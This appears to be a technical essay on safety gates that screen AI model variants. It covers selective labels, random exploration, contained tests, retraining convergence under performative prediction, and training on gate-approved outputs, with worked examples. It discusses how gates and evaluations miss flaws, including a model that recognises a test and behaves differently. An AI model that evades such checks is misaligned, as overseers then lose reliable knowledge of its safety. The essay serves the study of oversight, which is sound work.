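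If the learner can choose the order in which it judges variants, it can find a threshold with one mistake, compared with up to 70 in the earlier example. It starts with the highest score and works down, accepting each variant until one turns out to be unsafe, and then rejects everything that scores lower. This works for scores that can take any value, but only if a higher score always means that a variant is at least as safe. An unsafe variant in the blind spot can score very high, and the learner would then stop almost immediately and reject many safe variants.

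The order doesn't help much if knowing whether one kind of variant is safe reveals little about the others. Suppose there are 100 kinds with 100 variants each, and at most one kind is safe. The learner can try many kinds and make a mistake on nearly every one, or stop early and risk rejecting 100 safe variants. Devale and colleagues measure this difficulty by the size of the largest group of cases in which any one could be the only safe case and it is also possible that none is safe. If such groups can be arbitrarily large, the number of mistakes grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*.

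The number of mistakes grows in proportion to *n* if the rules allow every combination of safe and unsafe in groups of any size. Otherwise, if groups with at most one safe case have a maximum size, the number is logarithmic in *n* or constant. It is constant if a learner that chose the order and saw every label would make a limited number of mistakes.

If the true labels don't depend on what the learner does, the learner can also do well by accepting a random sample of variants and using the results to judge the rest. With threshold rules and 10,000 variants, a sample of 100 keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most about 200.

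These results apply most directly within a single round, because the learner must have all the candidates at the start, and the variants in later rounds don't exist until the gate has chosen their parents.

### Comparing gates when labels are missing

A new gate may look better than the old one only because nobody knows how the old gate's rejections would have turned out. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, addresses this difficulty in bail decisions. The records show whether a defendant came back to court only if a judge released the defendant before trial. Judges may also notice things that the records leave out, so the defendants they release can differ from those they detain in ways that an algorithm can't adjust for.

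Their method, contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges. For example, suppose two reviewers of model variants are each randomly assigned 1,000 variants, and one accepts 900 while the other accepts 700. To test a new gate, the owner applies it to the 900 variants that the lenient reviewer accepted, since their outcomes are known, and has it reject the 200 it rates riskiest. The owner then compares the number of unsafe variants among the remaining 700 with the number among the 700 that the strict reviewer accepted.

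*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) also relies on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In its simulation, an algorithm's bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime.

Contraction gives the owner no information about the 100 variants that even the lenient reviewer rejected. It also needs reviewers who differ, which an automated gate with one fixed threshold can't provide. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that inconsistent human decisions work as accidental experiments. An algorithm trained on them can correct past biases if the decisions were noisy enough, but otherwise it may preserve those biases or make them worse. Replacing a panel of inconsistent reviewers with one consistent gate may therefore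 improve current decisions but make the next gate harder to improve.

Where reviewers always reject, a model trained on outcomes has to extrapolate from other cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can measure human or machine accuracy on cases without labels, so the model's confidence isn't a safe guide there.

### What random acceptance buys

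A gate's owner can make up for the missing labels by accepting a random sample of rejected variants. Suppose the owner of the gate that rejects 122 variants releases one in ten of them. On average, about eight of these will be unsafe and four or five safe. Multiplying by ten gives estimates near the true figures of 77 and 45. The owner can combine these estimates with the outcomes of accepted variants to estimate the catch rate, though only roughly because the sample is so small.

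The owner has to choose at random which rejected variants to release. If the owner picks the ones that look most promising, the sample will contain too many safe variants, and the estimated catch rate will be too low.

Exploration can also improve later decisions. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) found this with job applications to a large US company. It compared human screeners with two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. One algorithm picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The other used an optimistic estimate of that chance, which favors applicants whose prospects are uncertain. Both algorithms learned from the results of earlier interviews.

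| Who chose the applicants | Estimated share eventually hired | Share Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploration lowered the hiring rate by five percentage points compared with the other algorithm, but the rate was still far above the human screeners' rate. It also gave the company information about applicants it would otherwise rarely have interviewed.

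Li and colleagues also had missing labels, because many of the applicants the algorithms chose had never been interviewed. For the hiring rates in the table, they inferred those applicants' outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar records. Two other checks, one using only interviewed applicants and one using differences in leniency between randomly assigned screeners, also favored the algorithms over the humans.

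Inferring missing labels has limits, though it avoids the need for exploration. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that guessing how rejected loan applicants would have repaid had only modest potential to improve credit scoring. Correcting the evaluation of the scoring model was more promising. Using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

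An owner can also bound the missing labels instead of guessing them, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proposes. Suppose 8% of accepted variants that score 70 are unsafe, and the risk changes by at most one percentage point for each point of score. A rejected variant that scores 60 then has a risk between 0% and 18%. For one that scores 30, the range is 0% to 48%, which is too wide to be much use.

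In a lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, the average range for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points when the algorithm knew how quickly the probability of repayment could change. But accepted cases alone aren't enough to estimate that speed. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small group of randomly accepted applicants, so even this method benefits from some exploration.

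### When releasing a rejected model is too dangerous

A lender can limit the cost of exploration by making small loans, and an employer loses little from one wasted interview. The harm from releasing an unsafe AI model may have no such limit. In the running example, 63% of rejected variants are unsafe, so accepting some of them at random would mostly release unsafe models. If any of them could cause severe or irreversible harm, a better estimate of the catch rate wouldn't justify the risk. The apple-tasting results don't show whether the risk is justified, because they are based on treating a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection as equally bad.

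Developers can study rejected variants without releasing them by running a random sample in a contained test, which imitates real work but has no connection to real users or systems. Valdrighi and colleagues note that missing labels aren't a problem for someone who can simulate how the world responds to decisions. Contained tests come closest to such a simulation when developers want to learn about the variant's own behavior, such as whether it guesses passwords when it lacks access.

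Tests are less informative about harm that depends on other people. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that exist only after acceptance. A rejected variant may already tend to guess passwords, and a good test can reveal that. But if the harm would depend on what a million users ask the variant to do, a rejected variant has no such outcome to observe, so the developer can only predict it.

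A contained test can also share the gate's blind spot. In the running example, the gate catches one of the 20 unsafe variants in its blind spot and 76 of the other 80. Suppose a contained test of all 1,000 variants finds every unsafe variant except those 20. The owner would then conclude that the gate catches 95% of unsafe variants (76 of 80), when it catches 77% (77 of 100). Testing more variants in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

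This is a practical worry because Anthropic's evaluation suite missed the most concerning early behavior of Claude Mythos Preview. More realistic contained tests might find such behavior, but they cost more to build and run, and they may still miss it if a model recognizes the test and behaves differently.

Contained tests are therefore better at identifying rejected variants that are worth reconsidering than at proving that those variants were safe. If a variant does well in them, the developer can give it a limited release, with close monitoring and a way to withdraw it. This provides some labels from real use at a lower risk than a general release. But the first users are seldom a random sample of the model's eventual users. Partners who use it for defensive cybersecurity, for example, may never give it the kinds of tasks it would fail at elsewhere.

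## Check whether retraining the gate will settle

An operator who collects new labels from general use, audits or limited releases will usually retrain the gate on them. Retraining changes the next candidates, so the operator soon has a reason to retrain again. Performative prediction is the theory of whether this process settles.

### The quantities involved

Let θ stand for the gate's settings, which may be a single threshold or millions of network weights. The distribution map D gives D(θ), the population that results. Each candidate *z* has some measurable features and a true label, and the loss ℓ(*z*; θ) is a number that grows with the gate's error on *z*. The performative risk is the gate's average loss on the population it produces:

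PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over candidates *z* drawn from D(θ).

The settings appear twice because changing the gate alters both its verdicts and its candidates. A performatively optimal gate minimizes this risk, but a performatively stable gate may not, since it is only guaranteed to have the lowest loss on the population it produces. Retraining can find only stable gates, because it fits the settings to the current population without accounting for how they will change it.

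Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced this framework, use a biased coin to show the difference between a stable setting and an optimal one. A feature *x* is either +1 or −1, the model predicts a chance of heads of ½ + θ*x*, and the true chance is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, so the prediction influences the coin. With squared error as the loss, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

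Suppose μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.25. When *x* is +1, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 77%, which is how often heads comes up. The optimal model predicts 90%, though heads comes up only 80% of the time. Its average loss is still lower than the stable model's (0.170 against 0.179), because its exaggerated predictions make the coin more predictable. Retraining the optimal model would raise its average loss.

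A stable gate is also much easier to recognize than an optimal one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the operator only has to retrain the gate on its own population and see whether it changes. To confirm that a gate is optimal, the operator would have to know what population every other possible gate would produce.

### The convergence theorem

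The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants. (The β and γ here have nothing to do with the ones in the model of repeated gates.)

- With a sensitivity of ε, a move of *d* in the settings moves the population by at most ε*d*. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which treats each population as a pile of earth and asks how much earth must travel how far to turn one pile into the other. If every candidate's score rises by 3 points, the distance is 3.
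- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If a candidate or the settings change by one unit, the slope changes by at most β.
- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the slope rises for each unit that the settings move away from their best value. A large γ means that the data, or a penalty on large settings, hold the gate firmly in place.

If ε is less than γ/β, exactly one gate is stable, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The proof compares two gates, θ and θ′, whose settings are a distance *d* apart.

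1. Their populations are at most ε*d* apart.
2. Retraining θ′ on its own population gives a new gate at the minimum of the loss there, where the average slope is zero.
3. At that same new gate, the average slope on the population of θ is at most βε*d*, because the two populations are so close.
4. On the population of θ, the slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum. The new gate is therefore at most βε*d*/γ away from that minimum, which is where retraining θ leads.

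One round of retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two gates by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same gate from any starting point, and further retraining leaves that gate unchanged. With a factor of 0.5, retraining closes 99% of the gap to that gate in seven rounds. With a factor of 0.9, it takes 44 rounds, or more than three and a half years of monthly retraining.

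The simplest example has a single number as its setting. The outcome is always 1 + εθ, the model predicts θ, and the loss is squared error. Retraining sets the next prediction to the outcome just observed, so

next value = 1 + ε × current value.

For squared error β equals γ, so the limit is 1. Starting from 0, the first six values are:

| ε | Values | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 | Tends to 2 |
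| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 | Grows without limit |
| −0.8 | 0, 1, 0.2, 0.84, 0.33, 0.74 | Oscillates and settles at 0.56 |
| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59 | Oscillates ever more widely |

Strictly speaking, the sensitivity is the absolute value of ε. The sign of ε shows whether the feedback reinforces a change or opposes it. If θ is a gate's strictness, feedback is positive when a stricter gate changes the candidates in a way that makes retraining tighten the gate further. This could happen if developers respond to each higher threshold by gaming the score more. Feedback is negative when a stricter gate improves the candidates so much that retraining loosens the gate.

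Retraining can fail to reach a stable value even when one exists. When ε is 1.2, the stable value is −5, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts at exactly −5. When ε is 1, there is no stable value, and retraining from 0 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if any of the theorem's conditions is dropped, retraining fails to converge on at least one problem, though it may still converge on many others. In a simulation with 18,357 credit records, applicants could alter three of their ten features. A version of retraining that takes one small step per round settled when ε was small, even though no value of ε in the experiment met the theoretical limit for that method. Failing the test is a warning, but it doesn't prove that a gate won't settle.

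The theorem also assumes that the operator sees the whole population. The first guarantee for samples was much weaker. It required ε to be below half the usual limit, and the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the number of measured features. If the operator wants accuracy δ and ε × δ is 0.1, each extra feature multiplies the required sample by about ten.

### Why gates are a hard case

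A tiny change in a gate's settings can reverse its decision on one kind of variant, which adds or removes all of that kind's descendants. No finite ε can bound such a jump in the population relative to the change in settings. The jumps may average out if there are many kinds of variant with widely spread scores. They are most serious when many candidates have nearly the same score, as a family of fine-tunes from one parent might.

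Such jumps occur in practice. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite a study of Wisconsin public schools, which gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumped at the cutoff.

A small example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a jump can prevent retraining from settling. For a gate, let θ be its estimate of the share of variants with some flaw. The gate tests for the flaw only if θ is at least ½. If it tests, developers remove the flaw from every variant; otherwise, every variant has it. Retraining sets θ to the share just observed.

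Starting from θ = 0, the gate doesn't test, every variant has the flaw, and retraining sets θ to 1. The gate then tests, the flaw disappears, and retraining sets θ back to 0. The estimate alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable setting exists. The optimal setting is ½, where the error is always ½, compared with an error of 1 every round under retraining. Even if the gate started there, retraining would move θ away from ½ after one round.

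Even without jumps, a stable gate is hard to find when the population reacts strongly. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that when εβ/γ is above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody has an efficient general method for that.

### Reusing older data

Retraining the alternating gate on all the data so far damps its swings, because θ becomes the average of every share observed. Starting from 0, θ then goes 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, converging to ½. But the flaw is still absent from all variants in one round and present in all of them in the next, so an operator who monitored only the gate's settings would think the problem had gone away.

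This is a case of a general result. A learning method has "no regret" if its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model in hindsight by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Farina and Perdomo prove that any deterministic no-regret method leads to a stable mixture, whatever the distribution map. To use the mixture, the operator picks one of the past models at random for each deployment. The mixture is stable because no single model would do better on average, by more than a small margin, on the data the mixture generates.

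The proof works even if the population jumps, and it extends to populations that depend on the whole history of deployed models, as a population descended from approved variants does. It also avoids needing exponentially many samples. Under strong convexity, the margin shrinks roughly as (log *T* + 1)/*T* over *T* rounds. If the constant is 1, the margin is 0.33 after 10 rounds and 0.06 after 100. An automated loop can run 100 rounds quickly, but the guarantee is of little use to a developer who retrains four times a year.

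A mixture is also an awkward safety gate. It includes the early, poor versions, and a developer who is allowed to resubmit variants can keep trying until a lenient version comes up. The gate can be stable on average and still accept everything in a few rounds. The method also requires the loss from every round, which an operator with one-sided labels doesn't have.

A smaller change is to retrain on the last few populations instead of only the latest. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that averaging the last two raises the limit for guaranteed convergence from 1 to about 1.155. This limit uses a different measure of how far the population moves, so it can't simply replace the 1 in the original theorem. The paper also proves that, under the original assumptions, no weighting of old populations can cut the worst-case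 fraction of error left after each round by more than half. If plain retraining leaves 80% of the error each round, no weighting can guarantee leaving less than 40%.

The one-line case shows that old data can stabilize a gate that overcorrects, but not one whose feedback reinforces itself. If retraining weights the last two outcomes equally, the next value is 1 + ε × the average of the last two values. With ε at −1.2, the sequence used to oscillate ever more widely, but now runs 0, 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66, 0.51, 0.30 and settles at 0.45. With ε at +1.2, it still grows without limit, though more slowly.

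Khorsandi and colleagues also simulated credit scoring with windows of different lengths. They measured how much a model's loss changed when the population reacted to it. Using two past populations instead of one cut this change by nearly half, especially in the early rounds. Longer windows helped further, but using all past data was little better than using the most recent half.

### Neural networks

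The theorem requires a loss that is convex in the settings, and the loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming that the population responds to a model's predictions and not to its weights. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is. Under a stricter limit on how the population can change, retraining a network converges to the neighborhood of a stable classifier. How close it gets depends on how well the network can fit the data.

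Their main example works much like a gate. It draws a candidate at random, rejects it with a probability that rises with its predicted risk, and replaces each rejected candidate with another random draw. The guarantee for neural networks applies if every candidate, however low its predicted risk, has more than a 67% chance of rejection. (For an idealized family of models, 50% is enough.) The gate in the two-by-two table rejects only 5% of safe variants. At that rate the formula gives a factor of 38, and the guarantee requires a factor below 1.

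Such a gate might still converge, because the theory does not apply outside its limit. In the experiments, a network with six hidden units converged when the minimum probability of rejection was 70% or 90%. But the replacements always come from the original population, so later candidates inherit nothing from survivors. Mofakhami and colleagues also leave open what happens when a population responds to decisions, which is how a gate usually affects its candidates.

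### Several gates that affect one another

Developers build on one another's models, so one developer's gate can change the candidates that another's gate will judge. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) extends the convergence test to this situation with a matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is an upper bound on how far learner *i*'s retrained model moves when learner *j*'s deployed model moves by one unit. Retraining converges if the spectral radius of the matrix, its long-run growth factor per round, is below 1. With only one learner, this is the original test.

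Suppose two gates each have an effect of 0.5 on themselves and 0.6 on each other. Each would settle on its own, but the spectral radius is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the theorem no longer guarantees that they will settle together. If the effect on each other were 0.4, the radius would be 0.9 and both would settle. The radius exceeds 0.5 only when each gate affects the other. If the first developer's gate affects the second's but not the reverse, the radius stays at 0.5, however strong that effect is.

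When the radius exceeds 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems in which every learner that sees only its own information, whatever its method, accumulates excess loss in proportion to time, for a period of roughly 1/(radius − 1). These are worst cases, so a pair of gates with a radius of 1.1 may do better. But an auditor who tests each gate separately could miss an instability that arises only when the gates interact.

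### What retraining favors

Strong feedback can leave a gate's ranking of variants intact. Suppose reviewers search harder for problems in variants that the gate scores as risky. The risk they record, measured relative to the average variant, might then be 0.1 × the true risk plus 0.9 × the gate's own score. Even if the gate's initial scores are unrelated to true risk, each retraining reduces their influence by 10%. The score converges to the true risk, because 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1.

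In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) calls the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model the "stable signal". If the feedback is 1.2 instead of 0.9, plain retraining diverges, but a penalty on large scores can make it converge. A penalty of δ divides both the stable signal and the multiplier on the old score by 1 + δ. If δ is 0.5, the multiplier falls to 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8, and the score converges to 0.1 ÷ (1.5 − 1.2), or a third of the true risk.

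The ranking is then right but the scale is wrong, which matters for a gate with a fixed threshold. If the operator sets the threshold at 0.3 to reject variants with a higher risk, a variant with a true risk of 0.6 still passes because its score is 0.2. Hardt gives a formula for correcting the scale, but the operator needs to know how strong the feedback is to use it.

The ranking can also fail if the feedback differs between kinds of variant. Suppose the feedback is 0.9 for agents that work alone and 0.5 for agents that work in teams, with no penalty. Solo agents end up with scores equal to their true risk, and team agents with scores a fifth of theirs. The gate would give lower risk scores to team agents than to equally risky solo agents because reviewers' searches depend less on its scores for team agents.

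The proof also assumes that every kind of variant keeps appearing in the population, though its share may change. A gate that eliminates one kind violates this assumption. The stable signal is whatever the labels consistently record, so if they record only harm that somebody noticed, the retrained gate will rank variants by noticeable harm.

### A stable gate can be inaccurate or unsafe

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable gate is within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one if the conditions of the original theorem hold and the loss changes with the candidate at a rate of at most *L*. Stable and optimal gates are therefore nearly the same when feedback is weak, but they can be far apart when it is strong. In the reviewers example with feedback of 1.2 and no penalty, the only stable score is −0.5 times the true risk, so the stable gate ranks the most dangerous variants as the safest, even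 though its scores would match the reviewers' records exactly.

An optimal gate isn't necessarily safe either, because the performative risk measures the gate's errors, not the harm that gets through. If every variant in the population were obviously unsafe, a gate could reject them all and make no errors.

Two further failures can occur once selection has left mostly unsafe variants that look like safe ones. Both are deductions from the definitions, not experimental findings.

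In the three-type example, a fixed gate eventually left 15 safe variants for every one in the blind spot. Suppose the operator retrains the gate on that population, with correct labels for every variant. The two remaining kinds have the same features, so the gate has to treat them alike. It misjudges 1 in 16 if it accepts them all and 15 in 16 if it rejects them all. Retraining therefore produces a gate that accepts everything, unless the loss counts wrongly accepting a variant as at least 15 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

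If later candidates are copies of the survivors, the next population has the same mix, and retraining returns the same gate. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a definition of stability for populations with memory that requires the gate to leave the population unchanged and to be the best gate for it. This gate meets both conditions and judges 94% of variants correctly, but its catch rate is zero.

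The second failure arises if detectably unsafe variants keep arriving and the operator trains only on variants the gate accepted, because only those have labels from use. For simplicity, suppose the gate either rejects every detectably unsafe variant or accepts everything. As long as it rejects them, its new training data contain none, so nothing in the data supports the rule against them, and a gate trained from scratch may drop it. In terms of the theorem, the data no longer constrain that part of the gate, so γ is zero there unless a penalty makes it nonzero, but a penalty on large settings pulls the rule toward zero.

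Suppose 10% of each round's 1,000 candidates come from the original mix and the rest are copies of survivors. Each round's 100 newcomers then include 36 that are detectably unsafe.

| Round | Detectably unsafe candidates | Gate's response | What retraining does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | Accepts all | Learns to reject them |
| 2 | 68 | Rejects all | Forgets them |
| 3 | 36 | Accepts all | Learns to reject them |
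| 4 | 68 | Rejects all | Forgets them |

The second round has 68 because about 32 copies of the earlier arrivals join the 36 newcomers. The cycle has the same form as 0, 1, 0, 1, and the gate readmits failures it had already learned to catch. An operator who looked only at even-numbered rounds would see the gate catch every detectable flaw.

Training on the last five rounds makes the gate forget less often, and it then accepts these variants in one round out of six. Keeping a permanent collection of past failures in the training data could prevent the cycle entirely, and so could labeling some rejected variants and training on them. Starting from the old gate's weights instead of from scratch may also slow the forgetting.

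A gate that keeps a rule learned from past failures isn't performatively stable, since retraining it on only the accepted variants from its own population could remove the rule. The operator should still prefer this gate. But keeping such rules doesn't help with the blind spot, because the variants there never had features the gate could use.

### Estimating epsilon from past changes

An operator can roughly estimate the strength of the feedback from three successive gates. In the one-line case with settings of 0, 1 and 1.5, the changes were 1 and 0.5, and their ratio, 0.5, is the ε that produced them. The operator can then predict that retraining will end at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2. Hardt proves that a similar calculation works for whole sets of predictions, if the response is linear and equally strong for all of them. With a penalty δ, the ratio must be multiplied by 1 + δ to get ε. The calculation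 works even if retraining is diverging, so the operator needn't wait for the gate to settle.

Sampling error can greatly distort the estimate because it divides one small difference by another. Suppose the true settings are 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375, and sampling error can shift each by up to 0.05. The estimated ratio could then be anywhere from −0.3 to 6.5. The estimate is most precise after a large change to the gate, but that is also when a linear approximation is least reliable.

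The test also fails if the population changes for reasons other than the gate. Suppose the gate has no effect on its candidates, but new training methods push its setting up by 0.1 every round. The ratio of successive changes is then 1, so the operator would conclude that the gate is on the edge of instability. Hardt shows that when the environment drifts, identifying the feedback from successive changes requires further assumptions.

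Slow responses cause the opposite error. If only a fifth of the population responds to a new gate each round, a comparison after one round shows 20% of the eventual effect, and a true ε of 1.5 looks like 0.3. After ten rounds about 89% of the effect is visible, but by then the operator has probably changed the gate again.

The operator can also compare populations directly. If the operator raises a threshold by 5 points and the average score then rises by 6, the population has moved by at least 1.2 units per unit of change in the gate. If the gate caused the whole rise, ε is at least 1.2. A ratio of 0.3 would be much less informative, because ε is the largest ratio over all possible changes, and the next change may move the population much more.

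An operator with a long record of gate changes could try to fit a model of the whole distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two errors in such a model, one from too little data and one from assuming the wrong form for the map. Data from a single gate can't separate the gate's effect from the features it responds to, so the record needs to include several gates, preferably chosen partly at random. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real dataset that records a distribution map by deploying a series of models. Most experiments in the field add an invented response to real data, so there is little evidence of which values of ε are typical.

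Running two gates side by side would give the most convincing estimate. The operator splits the survivors at random into two groups, applies the old gate to one and the new gate to the other for several rounds, and keeps their descendants apart. New training methods and other outside changes affect both groups, so a lasting difference larger than chance would explain must come from the gates. This is feasible in an automated loop but would double the work for a developer who trains a few large models a year. Both groups also need labels from a source other than the gates, or the operator will miss differences between the gates' blind spots.

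## Predict where training on approved outputs leads

Even if nobody retrains the gate, it can change the models it judges, because developers often train the next model on outputs the gate approved. This process selects among one model's answers instead of among whole models. Anthropic does something similar when it filters fine-tuning data with its monitoring tools.

### How the mix of outputs changes

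*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a loop in which a model produces *K* candidate outputs, a curator picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers users four images per prompt, and a public dataset collects the ones they choose to enlarge.

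Each output *x* has a score *r*(*x*), and the chance that the curator picks it is proportional to e^*r*(*x*). Call this quantity the output's weight. If *K* is very large and the new model reproduces the picks exactly, then

new share of *x* = old share of *x* × weight of *x* ÷ average weight.

Outputs with an above-average weight become more common, so the average weight rises. The rise each round equals the variance of the weights divided by their average, so the average keeps rising as long as the weights differ. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average tends to the highest weight present at the start and the variance tends to zero. A smaller *K* slows the process because no output's share can grow by more than a factor of *K* in one round.

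Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate scores answers for safety. Half of the first model's answers are obviously harmful, and the gate gives them a weight of 1. Another 40% are safe and get a weight of 2. The other 10% sound very assured but have a hidden flaw, and they get a weight of 4. The average weight is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.7, so the safe share after one round is 0.4 × 2 ÷ 1.7 = 47%.

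| Model | Obviously harmful | Safe | Hidden flaw | Average weight | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.70 | 0.81 |
| After round 1 | 29% | 47% | 24% | 2.18 | 1.20 |
| After round 2 | 14% | 43% | 43% | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| After round 3 | 5% | 32% | 63% | 3.22 | 1.10 |

The average weight rises every round, but the safe share starts to fall after the first round. The variance rises at first, as the rare answers with a high weight become common, but falls to 0.02 by round ten, when more than 99% of answers have the hidden flaw.

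The safe share grows only while the average weight is below 2, the weight of safe answers. More generally, each round of the update changes the average true safety of the outputs by the covariance between safety and weight, divided by the average weight. The covariance is positive at first because the gate mostly separates safe answers from obviously harmful ones. It turns negative when the main remaining contrast is between safe answers and flawed ones that the gate weights more heavily. An operator who checked true safety after one round would have seen an improvement and might have decided to continue.

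If the gate gave flawed answers the same weight as safe ones, their ratio would stay at 1:4, and in the long run 80% of answers would be safe. In both cases the limit is the first model's mix of top-scoring outputs. Under the theorem's assumptions, the loop can't produce anything the first model never produced.

Ferbach and colleagues also show that, for large *K*, *t* rounds of this loop have the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength 1/*t* for departing from the first model. Each extra round therefore weakens the implied penalty, even though filtering may look milder than training directly on the gate's score.

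### Convergence to the gate's built-in estimate

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a gate that only accepts or rejects. Their theory uses linear regression, in which an outcome *y* equals *x*ᵀθ* plus noise, and the model has to estimate the coefficients θ*. It makes a first estimate from a small set of real data and uses it to generate synthetic points. A verifier filters the points, and the model refits on the accepted ones alone. The verifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a point if

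|*y* − *x*ᵀθ_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + σ_c.

A smaller *r* makes the verifier stricter, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

One round can improve the model even if the verifier is somewhat biased. The first estimate is noisy because it comes from little data, and filtering pulls extreme estimates back toward θ_c. This reduces variance but adds bias, so the model improves if the reduction outweighs the added bias and there are enough synthetic points. Yi and colleagues prove that over many rounds the estimate converges to θ_c, however strict the verifier is, provided that the number of accepted points per round grows without limit. The model therefore converges to the truth if the verifier is unbiased, but a slight bias can make the early gains stop or reverse.

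The proof reduces to a problem with one number. Suppose the true mean of some quantity is 0, the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 1, and the gate accepts outputs within a fixed distance of 1. If the model's mean is below 1, the gate rejects more low outputs than high ones, so the accepted outputs have a higher mean than the full set. If the model's mean is above 1, the opposite happens. The gate rejects equal shares from both sides only when the mean is 1, the midpoint of the accepted range. Narrowing the range around that midpoint rejects more outputs on each side but doesn't change the mean at which the two shares are equal.

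| Accepted range | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| −1 to 3 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The model started with the right mean, and both gates made it worse. The stricter gate just did so faster.

Many safety gates have a single threshold, so their accepted range has no midpoint. Yi and colleagues prove that the process then never settles. If the gate accepts everything above 0, the model's mean rises from 0 to 0.80, then 1.17, then 1.40. The steps keep shrinking, but the mean grows without limit. Real scores usually have a maximum, so it is more realistic to expect outputs to move toward whatever extreme the gate scores highest, such as refusing everything.

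### The experiment with 500 images

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In each round, a second network scored the generated digits by how real they looked, and the generator retrained on the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better generators. After 40 rounds, the best generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality got much worse.

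The strongest verifier had trained on all 60,000 images, so it passed on information the generator had never seen directly. With weaker verifiers, the generator plateaued early or got worse. When the generator also started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved the generator.

In longer runs of 50 rounds, a second measure, based on how well the generator accounts for held-out real images, improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. It ended at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real images (lower is better). The images continued to look more realistic, which was what the verifier selected for, so a developer who tracked only that criterion would have missed the decline.

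### When some curators are adversarial

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, suppose that a share φ of the curators is malicious, perhaps hired by a rival company, and picks outputs by a different score. Let *w* be the weight that honest curators give an output, which here stands for its true quality, and *v* the weight that malicious ones give it. With many candidates per pick, average true quality changes each round by

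(1 − φ) × variance of *w* ÷ average *w* + φ × covariance of *w* and *v* ÷ average *v*.

The first term is never negative, so true quality rises despite the malicious curators if the two weights are positively correlated across the model's current outputs. If the weights are negatively correlated, quality is no longer guaranteed to rise, but it falls only if the second term outweighs the first.

For example, suppose honest curators give safe answers twice the weight of unsafe ones and malicious curators do the reverse, so the correlation is as negative as it can be. If at most a third of the curators are malicious, the model still converges to giving only safe answers. With 40% malicious, it settles at 80% safe answers, and with two-thirds or more, it converges to giving none.

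Wei and Zhang tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and simulated users who preferred some classes to others. When an attack chose which 20% of the preference labels to flip, the average true score fell steadily until the model produced mostly the least preferred classes. When they flipped 20% at random, the score rose slightly and then fluctuated, and results varied widely between runs. The damage from a given number of wrong labels can therefore vary greatly with which labels are wrong.

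A safety gate can have this problem without malicious curators. If it combines a harm classifier with a judge that favors confident answers, and confident answers are more often unsafe, the judge has the same effect as malicious curators would.

### What fresh real data change

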